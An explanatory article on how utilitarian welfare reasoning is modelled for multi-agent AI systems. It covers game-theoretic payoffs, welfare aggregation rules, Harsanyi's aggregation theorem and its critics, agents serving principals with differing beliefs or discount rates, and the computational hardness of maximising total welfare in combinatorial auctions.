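# Utilitarian reasoning in multi-agent systems and how it is modelled computationally

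## What does it mean for an artificial agent to reason in utilitarian terms?

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and selects its own actions. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and whose choices affect one another's results, such as delivery robots in a hospital corridor or trading programs on an exchange. An agent reasons in utilitarian terms when it chooses actions based on the total welfare of everyone they affect, including, in the hospital, patients who have to step around the robots. The idea comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham and his successors. In its simplest version, act utilitarianism, an act is right if no available alternative produces more total welfare.

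To apply utilitarianism, a machine needs numbers for welfare and a procedure for choosing an action based on them. Researchers took most of these tools from economics and game theory, along with a confusing use of the word "utilitarian", which for some years could mean little more than "using utilities".

### Utilities and games

A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for one agent or person. Doyle (1992) derived utility from preferences in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, a survey in which he urged artificial intelligence researchers to take economics as seriously as logic. If an agent can compare any two alternatives, never prefers both A to B and B to A, and prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, then one can assign each alternative a number so that the agent always prefers the alternative with the higher number. Choosing well then means choosing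 the alternative with the highest number. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so an outcome with a utility of 10 is better than one with a utility of 5, but it can't be called twice as good.

In most real choices, the results are uncertain, so the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products to get the action's expected utility. In Doyle's example, an action leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to one worth 7 with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8. The agent's choices now depend on the distances between utilities as well as their order. But the scale has no natural zero or unit, so doubling all of an agent's utilities and adding ten to each would not change its choices.

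This theory is enough for an agent acting alone. When there are other agents, the result of an action also depends on what they do, so game theory is needed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, the field covers outcomes that "might have been intended by none of the agents". Its basic unit is the joint action, which consists of one action for each agent. A game lists the agents, their possible actions, and the utility each agent gets from every joint action.

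In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game, each agent can cooperate or defect. The numbers below come from Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), and each cell gives the row agent's utility first.

| | Column agent cooperates | Column agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives the row agent a utility of 5 rather than 3 if the column agent cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the column agent defects. Defecting is better in both cases, and because the game is symmetrical, the same is true for the column agent. Both therefore defect and get 1 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a joint action from which no agent can increase its own utility by changing its action alone.

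Mutual defection is also a poor result, because each agent would have had 3 if both had cooperated. An outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, but the other three outcomes are, including the two unequal ones, where any change would leave the agent with 5 worse off. A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Overfishing and traffic jams have this structure.

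The total welfare of a joint action, which economists also call utilitarian social welfare, is the sum of the payoffs in its cell. It is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one agent cooperates, and 2 at the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán remarks that a designer who asks for agents that reach equilibrium has here implicitly chosen 2 over 6. When behaviour is uncertain, the agents' expected utilities can be added in the same way. If the row agent cooperates half the time and the column agent a quarter of the time, their expected utilities are 1.375 and 2.625, and the expected total is 4.

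### Two senses of one word

Bentham used "utility" to mean the pleasure an action produces minus the pain. Doyle recounts how economists abandoned this definition because explaining everyday behaviour with it required them to invent rather exotic pleasures and pains. They kept the mathematics without the psychology, so utility became a number that represents whatever an agent prefers. The concept no longer included concern for everybody's happiness, which had been the point of Bentham's doctrine.

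Computer scientists in the 1990s adopted the economists' version of utilitarian reasoning. Parsons and Wooldridge, in *An Introduction to Game Theory and Decision Theory*, noted a growing interest in both theories among people who build agents. In September 1998 the US National Science Foundation began funding a project at Carnegie Mellon University (award 9734923, $311,500, running to the end of 2001) whose abstract calls utilitarian reasoning "an area of emerging interest in multi-agent systems". The project was to apply non-cooperative game theory, the branch in which each party pursues its own utility and nobody can enforce an agreement, to interactions between computer-based agents. It would use the results to study cooperation. The abstract does not mention summed welfare, which Bentham's utilitarianism aims to maximize.

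The project was very probably the work of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. She lists herself in her curriculum vitae as principal investigator of "Game-theoretic Foundations for Multi-agent Systems", with the same funder and years, when she held a chair at Carnegie Mellon. She gives no award number, so this identification is based on the university, dates and subject.

The neutral name for what the abstract describes is utility-based reasoning, which means choosing by expected utility, whoever's utility it is. An agent that reasons this way may be entirely selfish. Utilitarian reasoning in the moral sense is a special case in which the agent maximises the sum of the utilities of everyone affected. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish and utilitarian agents choose opposite actions. A selfish agent defects whatever the other does, because defecting gives it 5 rather than 3 if the other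 cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. A utilitarian agent cooperates whatever the other does, because cooperating gives a total of 6 rather than 5 if the other cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. Two utilitarian agents are in effect playing a common-payoff game, in which every joint action gives all agents the same utility, and they both cooperate for a total of 6.

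A utilitarian agent paired with a selfish one gets 0, and its partner gets 5. By its own standard it chose correctly, because defecting would have reduced their total from 5 to 2.

Around the time of the Carnegie Mellon award, a panel at a 1997 British workshop discussed whether an agent that behaves like this is still rational. *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998) records the discussion. Its introduction starts from the rough idea that a rational agent acts in its own best interest, then gives the formal version, that it maximises its utility. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist, objected to treating the two as so easily interchangeable. He argued that the theory of rational choice, properly understood, is an empty shell that takes an agent's motives as given, whether they are money, art or the good of others, and finds the best move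 to serve them. A designer can therefore make an agent benevolent or concerned for its group without making it any less rational, though it may well become less competitive. Castelfranchi blamed economists and game theorists for the confusion. He complained that they all call the distinction between rationality and selfishness obvious and then forget it, so that agents built on the formalism end up selfish.

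Castelfranchi was right about the logic, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. The selfish and utilitarian agents just described follow the same rule, "take the action with the higher number", but the number measures something different for each. The panel disagreed on the separate question of whether it is wise to build the utilitarian agent.

### Sum, minimum and product

The prisoner's dilemma shows how concern for everyone differs from selfishness. It does not distinguish between kinds of concern for everyone, because almost any reasonable measure of the common good favours mutual cooperation there. Distinguishing them requires a case in which the benefits fall unevenly. Suppose that three agents have to settle on one of three plans, which are worth the following to them.

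| Plan | Utilities of the three agents | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | **21** | 1 | 100 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | **6** | 216 |
| C | 9, 7, 4 | 20 | 4 | **252** |

Nisarg Shah's *Reverting to Simplicity in Social Choice* describes the general method, which is to give each participant a utility function, combine the individual utilities into one number, and choose the outcome that maximises it. The three columns on the right show the three usual ways to combine the utilities. Total welfare is their sum, and is highest under plan A, at 21. Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off individual, and is highest under plan B, at 6. Nash welfare is the product of the utilities, and is highest under plan C, at 252.

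Plan A is best for two agents and leaves the third with almost nothing. This inequality does not affect the sum, because a point counts the same whichever agent receives it. The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent's utility, so it would still rank B first if plan C gave its two better-off agents a thousand each. The product is a compromise between the two. It rises with every gain, but by a larger proportion when the gain goes to an agent who has little, and it is zero if any agent gets zero. (It makes sense only for utilities that are not negative.) Moving from A to C lowers total welfare by one point and raises the worst-off agent's utility from 1 to 4, so C ranks above A by the product but below it by the sum.

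All three plans are Pareto optimal, because switching from any one to another leaves someone worse off. So an engineer who wants agents to serve "the group" must still choose among the columns, and the design is utilitarian only if the engineer chooses the sum. Summing also assumes that a point for one agent is worth a point for another, which isn't guaranteed when each utility scale's zero and unit can be chosen freely. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities despite this problem.

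### From a utility function to a decision

So far, someone has looked at a table and picked the best entry for each agent, but a program needs explicit instructions to do this. The main argument of the National Science Foundation abstract is that, because people have to program such agents, research must supply explicit models of how an agent reaches a solution. According to the abstract, traditional game theory had never tried to do so. Game theorists had mostly described what rational players would end up doing. The project proposed to treat agents as "simple inferential machines" that derive a solution from axioms and rules of inference.

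In this style of computation, called symbolic reasoning, an agent derives conclusions from explicit statements using explicit rules of inference. The row agent in the prisoner's dilemma might start from the following statements.

1. The other agent cooperates or defects.
2. If it cooperates, defecting gives me 5 and cooperating gives me 3.
3. If it defects, defecting gives me 1 and cooperating gives me 0.
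4. If one of two actions gives more in every case, take it.

The agent can derive "defect" from these statements by checking each case mechanically. If the second and third statements instead compare total welfare, which is 5 for defecting against 6 for cooperating in one case and 2 against 5 in the other, the same check yields "cooperate". One advantage of the symbolic form is that anyone can see which premise made the difference.

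The derivation was easy because one action was better whatever the other agent did. The stag hunt, another standard game, has no such action. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two hunters who go for the stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 in any case, and one who goes for the stag alone gets 1. Each hunter therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. Even though both know all the payoffs, each needs further premises about what the other will do, while the other needs the same kind of premises about him. This is why the project is interested in belief revision, the rules by which an agent corrects its assumptions when it meets the same partners repeatedly and learns from them.

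Logic alone does not produce good decisions. Doyle used the name logicism for the view, then widespread in artificial intelligence, that thinking is a matter of consistent beliefs and sound inferences. He wrote that the only advice such a theory has for a reasoner is "If it's sound, do it!" A program that followed this advice would endlessly draw valid but worthless conclusions, because the logical form of an inference does not show whether it is worth the effort. Utilities supply a standard for what is worth doing but no method of reasoning, and the Carnegie Mellon project was an attempt to give agents both by combining utilities with logic.

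An agent can also choose well without calculating. Doyle distinguished explicitly rational choices, which an agent makes by calculating and comparing alternatives, from implicitly rational ones, which are the best available however the agent reached them. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with similar tastes may make the best choice without calculating anything. Doyle thought that designers should normally prefer implicit rationality because it takes less computation. Another National Science Foundation award (number 9702132) supported work based on a similar idea, which aimed to let agents benefit from shared rules of behaviour so that they need not work out the best course of action afresh each time.

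### Welfare in the agent and welfare as a yardstick

A system of agents may produce high total welfare even if none of them calculates it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose the designer fines each defector 3. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector brings 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 for cooperating. Two selfish agents will therefore cooperate, so neither pays the fine and total welfare is 6, although only the designer was trying to raise the total.

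Castelfranchi described the same choice in the panel that Binmore and colleagues recorded. The panellists had to say whether an agent should believe Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society or J. B. Priestley's contrary view that we are members of one body. Castelfranchi thought both were ideology. He said that external incentives, such as a tax on pollution, can make self-directed agents serve a group, and so can pro-social motives that are designed in or learned. Human societies use both, and he wanted experiments to show where each works better.

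Ken Binmore, an economist, put less weight on motives. He argued that a workable society "cannot rely on people being saints", and that only arrangements that are equilibria, in which everyone already has an incentive to do their part, will last. His argument is strong when agents have separate owners, because the owner of a utilitarian agent that repeatedly gets 0 while its selfish partner gets 5 has good reason to replace it. The argument is much weaker when one designer sets the preferences of all the agents, because the designer can make them utilitarian as easily as selfish. Jim Doran, a computer scientist on the same panel, made a similar point when he observed that robots collecting pucks together are in a very different position from people trying to live happily. He argued that what an agent should represent about its society depends on which property of the system one wants to maximise.

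Doyle had already warned against confusing an artificial agent's preferences with the value of the system to its user, its designer or a bystander. The two may differ by mistake, or on purpose, as when one person builds agents to compete with each other.

Much research deliberately keeps agents' reasoning separate from welfare, which the designer uses to evaluate the system. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, asks how designers can harness self-interest for desirable outcomes, which is Binmore's programme in computational form. Maddux (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems under Constraints and Welfare Objectives*, moves from the field's older focus on equilibria towards welfare as an aim. Ulle Endriss and Nicolas Maudet, in *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems*, studied an intermediate case in which agents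 negotiate over resources and each decides locally whether to accept a proposed deal. The designer first picks a measure of social welfare, which need not be the sum of individual utilities, and then works out an acceptance criterion such that the deals agents agree to will improve it. Each agent then applies a test that serves the group, though it may not know the group's total.

These designs can be hard to tell apart by behaviour until conditions change. Two agents that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma may be adding up utilities, avoiding a fine, or following a rule that somebody else derived. If the fine is removed, the selfish pair will defect in the next round, while the utilitarian pair will keep cooperating because the fine was never their reason for doing so.

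## Why add up utilities, and can they be compared?

A designer who wants agents to serve a group can have them maximise the sum, the minimum or the product of its members' utilities, and needs a reason to prefer the sum. Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone concerned, but Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham's work contains no argument for adding. Harsanyi offered one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he derived the sum from conditions on rational choice under risk that do not themselves involve adding utilities.

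### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about a fixed group of individuals and a social observer, who is anyone ranking outcomes from the standpoint of the whole group. Here the observer is the agent that has to choose on the group's behalf. The individuals and the observer rank lotteries as well as outcomes, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has three premises.

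1. Each individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
3. Whenever all the individuals are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

The axioms are named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and Harsanyi used a version by Jacob Marschak. It requires that a person can rank any two lotteries, and that if Q falls between P and R in the ranking, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. Replacing one part of a lottery with something equally good must also leave the lottery equally good. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as though maximising expected utility, and we can use their comparisons between lotteries to assign a number to each outcome. If the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 10, then an outcome exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best and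 a 40% chance of the worst gets 6.

Economists call the third premise Pareto indifference. Harsanyi thought that all this was very little to ask, and Mongin (1994) quotes his description of the philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial". Yet they imply that the observer's utility W is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from a constant that affects no choice:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

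By the third premise, two lotteries that give every individual the same expected utility must also have the same value for the observer, so W depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each individual's expected utility lies halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, and the observer's lies halfway between the observer's two values. The same reasoning applies to any other probability, so whenever the list of individual utilities moves some fraction of the way from one point to another, W moves the same fraction of the way between its values at those points. W must therefore have a constant slope in every direction. This means an extra point for agent 1 always adds the same amount, the weight w₁, to W, however much agent 1 or anyone else already has.

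An example shows how the minimum and the product fail. Two agents can either have a utility of 5 each for certain or face a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each agent expects 5 either way and is indifferent. The sum is 10 in both cases, so an observer who adds utilities is indifferent too. An observer who multiplies the utilities in each outcome values the toss at 0 and the certain option at 25, and one who takes the minimum values them at 0 and 5. Both of these observers prefer the certain option, although neither agent does. An observer could instead multiply the agents' *expected* utilities, which gives 25 for both options. But then the toss is worth 25 although each of its possible results is worth 0, and nobody who satisfies the axioms can rank a lottery above everything it might lead to.

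The theorem does not fix the weights. If the observer only has to be indifferent when every individual is indifferent, a weight could be negative, and Harsanyi noted that ruling this out takes one more postulate. Greaves uses a stronger third premise, which also requires the observer to prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody. That makes every weight positive, but an observer who counts one person a hundred times as much as another still meets all the conditions.

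### Do these utilities measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents a person's choices among lotteries, and none of the premises connects it with how well the person's life is going. Suppose a patient finds a partial recovery exactly as good as a fifty-fifty gamble between a full recovery and none. If her utility is set at 0 for no recovery and 10 for a full one, it is 5 for a partial one. But a partial recovery might improve her welfare only a quarter as much as a full one, and she might accept it in place of the gamble because she hates gambling. On the same scale, her welfare levels would then be 0, 2.5 and 10.

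With two such patients, either both recover partially, or one recovers fully and the other not at all. The utilities add up to 10 in both cases, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent if the patients count equally. The welfare levels add up to 5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a utilitarian who adds welfare chooses the unequal outcome.

Harsanyi replied that Sen's proposal was a "cumbersome camouflage operation", because everyone would go on maximising a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, as utilitarians do, while refusing to call those utilities welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway. She tentatively holds that words such as "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity before decision theory existed. People could say that one state was better for someone than another, but "a quarter of the way from worst to best" had no settled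 meaning until somebody specified how to measure it, and lotteries are one way to do so.

*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) describes a setting in which von Neumann–Morgenstern utility coincides with Alt's utility, a measure that does not rely on risk. It attributes this to one of Harsanyi's axioms, which is much stronger than it looks. The result therefore supports Harsanyi's argument only for people who still accept the axiom once they know how strong it is.

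According to Greaves's argument, lotteries are a legitimate way to measure welfare, but not the only one. A hospital that has patients' own ratings of their health can add those up instead, and the total may favour a different treatment from the sum of lottery-based utilities.

### Units and weights

Even if each person's utilities measure that person's welfare, we still need a way to compare one person's numbers with another's. A utility scale has no natural unit, so we can multiply all of the third agent's numbers in the earlier three-plan example by five without changing its choices. The table below shows the result.

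| Plan | Utilities of the three agents | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 5 | 25 | 5 | 500 |
| B | 6, 6, 30 | **42** | 6 | 1,080 |
| C | 9, 7, 20 | 36 | **7** | **1,260** |

Plan B now has the highest sum instead of plan A, though nobody's preferences have changed. The plan with the highest minimum has also changed, from B to C, because finding the worst-off agent also requires comparing one agent's numbers with another's. Only the product gives the same answer as before, because all three products are five times larger.

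Multiplying the third agent's utilities by a suitable number k can give any of the plans the highest sum. The sums are 20 + k for A, 12 + 6k for B and 16 + 4k for C, so A has the highest sum when k is below 4/3, C when k is between 4/3 and 2, and B when k is above 2. Multiplying by k has the same effect as giving the third agent a weight of k in Harsanyi's formula, so choosing the units and choosing the weights are the same decision.

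The product avoids this problem, but adding a constant to one agent's utilities can change which option has the highest product. Adding 20 to each of the third agent's original utilities also leaves its preferences unchanged. The sums become 41, 38 and 40, so A still has the highest. The products become 2,100, 936 and 1,512, so the choice moves from C to A. Anyone who uses the product therefore has to fix a zero point for each agent. Kaneko and Nakamura's Nash social welfare function (1979), which *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts with Harsanyi's approach, measures utilities from an outcome that everyone regards as among the worst possible.

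The most familiar remedy is to measure everyone's utility in a common unit. A hospital could ask what each patient would pay for each plan, or count the minutes of waiting it saves them, and add up the pounds or minutes. This assumes that a pound or a minute is worth the same to everyone, but a poor patient may be able to offer only £10 to avoid a pain that a rich one would pay £500 to avoid. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people against the many economists who reject them, and draws on a unit closer to welfare, Edgeworth's just perceivable increment of happiness. Using this unit assumes that the smallest improvement one person can notice matters as much as the smallest that another can notice. It doesn't help with a delivery robot, whose utilities are whatever numbers its designer chose.

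A designer can also scale every agent to the same range, so that its worst plan gets 0 and its best gets 1. In the example the totals are then 2 for A, 1 for B and 1.6 for C, whatever units the agents started with. This treats all agents as having the same amount at stake, so a patient for whom the worst plan is a mild nuisance has as much influence as one for whom it is a disaster. The result also depends on which plans are on the list. If a plan D is added that gives each agent 1 on the original scales, no agent prefers it to any other plan, but it widens the ranges of the first two agents. The totals for A, B and C become 2, 2.11 and 2.16, so the choice changes from A to C.

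The last remedy is to give everyone equal weight. Greaves cites versions of the theorem that yield an unweighted sum by adding an axiom of anonymity, under which it makes no difference which individual is which. Equal weighting is attractive as a moral principle, but it has no content until somebody fixes the units, because rescaling one person's utility turns equal weights into unequal ones. Harsanyi wrote that further postulates could exclude unequal weights only so far as comparisons of utility have an objective basis. He thought they had some, and that if two people show no observable difference, it is bad inductive reasoning to suppose that one has a greater capacity for satisfaction than the other.

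Engineers often set the weights themselves. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with several users as maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights set from outside the system and rules about authority and privacy. The weights are equal when the assistant schedules a meeting, but when users give conflicting instructions, the one with more authority takes absolute precedence. This approach determines what the assistant should do without comparing anyone's welfare. Any remedy that relies on what people report assumes that they report truthfully.

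### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everyone accepts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked how an agent should act on behalf of two people, its principals, who hold different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, later stated the result more cleanly.

In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each expects a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

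A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot carry out this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake. If it is between 1/3 and 2/3, they get half each, and if it is above 2/3, Alice gets it all. Colour could affect the division only by breaking a tie when her share is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, and even then at least one of them expects less than 27.

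Critch proved that for a policy to be Pareto optimal by the principals' own expectations, the agent must judge each principal's prospects using that principal's beliefs, and multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the agent has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 1/2 each and the cake is red. Alice had given red a probability of 0.9, so her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Bob had given it 0.1, so his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine tenths of the total weight, so she gets the cake. The arithmetic is the same as for updating beliefs on new evidence, but here it determines how much each principal's interests count. If the principals hold the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

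The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It also does not specify the starting weights, and Critch points out that a policy of serving only one player is Pareto optimal too.

A more serious difficulty for a utilitarian is that the bet lowers the actual total: halving the cake produces 40, while the bet produces 30 whatever the colour turns out to be. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because each is confident that the other is mistaken. An agent that maximised their total welfare would halve the cake every time. This conflict between the total and what the individuals want cannot arise in such a case when everyone shares the same beliefs, at least with equal weights. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for the view that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs deserve no such deference. That seems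 right for a hospital's agent, which should not neglect a patient for having made a bad forecast. Critch, however, had in mind two nations or companies deciding whether to build a machine together. Both have to consent first, and they may well build rival machines if the joint policy looks worse to them than a bet would.

### When people discount the future differently

People may also agree on the facts but differ in their patience. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, studied an agent that acts for several such people, called its principals. Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. Every principal has a reward for each action and a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives after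 j steps is multiplied by λʲ. The agent maximises the sum of the principals' expected discounted rewards.

In the paper's main example, a different Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year of the expansion, they each pay $1 million and earn nothing, and every year afterwards they each earn $6 million. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The paper's formula gives these discounted values, in millions of dollars.

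| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **11.00** | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | **4.50** | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to, but their total utility is highest if they wait two years. The first year of waiting lowers Alice's utility by 0.67 and raises Bob's by 1.67. With each further year, her loss is two thirds of the previous year's and his gain is one third. In the third year she would lose 0.30 and he would gain only 0.19, so waiting that long would lower the total. (The paper prints the highest total as 14.2, but its formula yields 14.11.)

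Nothing about the hotel has changed by then, so the agent needs to keep count of the years. With a single discount factor, one fixed action for each state would be enough. An agent that recalculated each January as if it were the first year would always decide to wait two more years, and would end up with 13.50. Choosing randomly, with a 1/4 probability of expanding each year, does slightly better, with an expected total of 13.67.

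The most patient principal matters most in the long run, so the algorithm first finds the best strategy for that principal alone. It breaks ties in favour of the next most patient principal, and so on down the list. For the hotel, this strategy is to expand immediately, which gives a total of 13. The algorithm then works out what each principal would gain or lose if the agent departed from this strategy at a given step. An impatient principal's gains fade faster than a patient one's losses, so after some number of steps no departure can raise the total. The algorithm lays out all the choices up to that point and solves them from the last step backwards. For the hotel, waiting in each of the first two years raises the total, by 1.00 and then by 0.11.

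Bahmani and colleagues proved that some optimal strategy always involves no randomising and depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. If the discount factors are not too close together, their algorithm finds such a strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In an example they constructed, factors of 10/19 and 11/21 require looking 762 steps ahead, while the closer pair 1000/1999 and 1001/2001 requires about 166 million. Forbidding the agent to count steps does not make the problem easier. Deciding whether any strategy without memory reaches a given total is NP-hard, so an efficient general method very probably does not exist.

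The choice of units also matters here. A dollar a year forever is worth 3 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob, because she discounts less, so adding their values gives her twice the influence over any permanent change. Dividing each owner's value by what a dollar a year forever is worth to them changes the best wait to three years, with a total of 6.14, compared with 6.11 for two years. The method works with either choice, since a designer can multiply the rewards by any weights beforehand, but it doesn't help the designer choose.

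### Who gets what

Even if everyone agreed on the units, the facts and the discount rate, many people would still object that the sum ignores inequality. John Rawls gave the best-known version of this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person may sensibly accept pain this year for a greater benefit next year, because the same person suffers and gains. Rawls argued that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person, and so ignore the separateness of persons. Under plan A with its original numbers, two agents get 10 each and the third gets 1, and the others' gain does not compensate the third.

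In a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper, the economist Peter Diamond argued against the second premise, that the observer should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In a hospital version of his example, there is one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Ben, who would each gain 1 from it. Giving the dose to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben. Under one of the axioms, replacing part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the lottery as good as before, so tossing a coin for the dose is as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. If he is right, the observer should not satisfy the axioms even if every individual does.

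Utilitarians can answer that Diamond has described the outcomes too thinly. If it is bad for Ben to be passed over without a chance, then "Ann gets the dose without a draw" is a worse outcome than "Ann gets the dose after a draw", and the sum of utilities is already higher with the coin toss. This saves the theorem but weakens it, because a theorist who can redescribe outcomes whenever the axioms give an awkward result can reconcile the axioms with almost any preference. Utilitarians can also answer that once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, giving her the dose is the same act that seemed unfair before the toss, so someone with Diamond's preference apparently ought to keep tossing. Diamond's defenders will say that Ben has had his chance, but this makes the history of an outcome part of its value, as the first answer proposed.

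Egalitarians can reject the third premise instead. Suppose one coin toss decides which of two patients gets 10 and which gets 0, while another decides whether both get 10 or both get 0. Each patient has the same prospects either way, so Pareto indifference requires the observer to be indifferent between the tosses. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the second toss, because it always leaves the patients equal.

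The usual reply to Rawls is that utilitarians add up utilities, not goods. An extra £100 normally does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximising total utility often means sharing money out. Harsanyi also argued from impartiality, imagining someone who chooses for a group with an equal chance of turning out to be any of its members. With the original numbers, that person expects 7 from plan A, 6 from B and 6.67 from C, and so chooses A, which also has the highest total. Rawls placed people behind a similar veil of ignorance but had them maximise the minimum, which leads to B. Greaves calls this rule "highly non-standard" for decisions under risk, and it gives no weight to gains for better-off agents. Harsanyi is more convincing about what a self-interested person would choose behind the veil, but he doesn't answer Rawls's original complaint. The person behind the veil trades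 one possible life of her own against another, while the third agent ends up with 1 without ever having agreed to that gamble.

Prioritarians, whom Greaves mentions as rivals to utilitarians, also add up welfare, but they first transform each person's welfare so that gains to the badly off count for more. If they use square roots, plans A, B and C score 7.32, 7.35 and 7.65, so they choose C. Whether this conflicts with Harsanyi depends on what the original numbers measure. If they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, an observer who maximises the expected total of their square roots violates Pareto indifference. But the numbers might instead be welfare levels of people who dislike risk, like the patient who would settle for a partial recovery. If those people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the square roots of their welfare, the prioritarian's total is the sum that Harsanyi's theorem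 supports.

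## How is the option with the greatest total welfare found?

Finding the best of three plans takes three additions. Larger problems are difficult because the number of options multiplies with every extra agent. If each of n agents has k actions, there are kⁿ joint actions. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions, which a computer can check in an instant. Forty such agents have about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 385 years.

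A program that maximizes total welfare has to find the best option without checking most of the others. It also relies on the agents to report their utilities, but they may misreport them or only be able to rank the options.

### Why the search is hard

Researchers have studied this problem closely in combinatorial auctions, where bidders make offers for bundles of items. In the winner determination problem, the auctioneer must choose the set of bids with the largest sum, without giving any item to two bidders. If bidders offer exactly what each bundle is worth to them, the solution is the allocation with the greatest total welfare.

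In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three bidders compete for two items, X and Y. One offers 6 for X, another offers 5 for Y, and the third offers 9 for the pair. A greedy auctioneer, who accepts the highest bid and then the next highest bid for items still available, sells the pair for 9. Accepting the two smaller bids would have brought in 11.

A fast method that finds the best set of bids in every auction is unlikely to exist. If each bid is drawn as a dot and a line joins any two bids that share an item, the auctioneer needs the set of dots with the greatest combined value and no lines between them. This is the maximum weight independent set problem, which is NP-hard. Any such drawing can also be turned into an auction by treating each line as an item and each dot as a bid for all the lines that touch it, so a fast method for every auction would also solve every independent set problem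 quickly. According to *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions* (2026), the auctioneer's problem remains NP-hard even if each bidder wants only one particular bundle.

Even a nearly optimal total is hard to guarantee in the worst case. With n bids, accepting only the highest one guarantees at least 1/n of the best total, because the best total is the sum of at most n bids. *Opportunity Cost Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions* cites a proof that no efficient method can guarantee a substantially better fraction in general unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe.

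These results concern the hardest possible auctions, and real ones are often much easier. *Linear Programming helps solving large multi-unit combinatorial auctions* makes this point and uses a branch-and-bound program, which accepts or rejects bids one at a time and calculates an upper limit on the total still achievable. Once such a program has found the total of 11 in the example, it can ignore every selection that includes the bid of 9, because none of them can do better. The limits come from linear programming, which quickly solves an easier problem in which the auctioneer may accept fractions of a bid. *Statistical mechanics of combinatorial auctions* applied methods from physics to randomly generated auctions and found transitions between easy and hard regimes.

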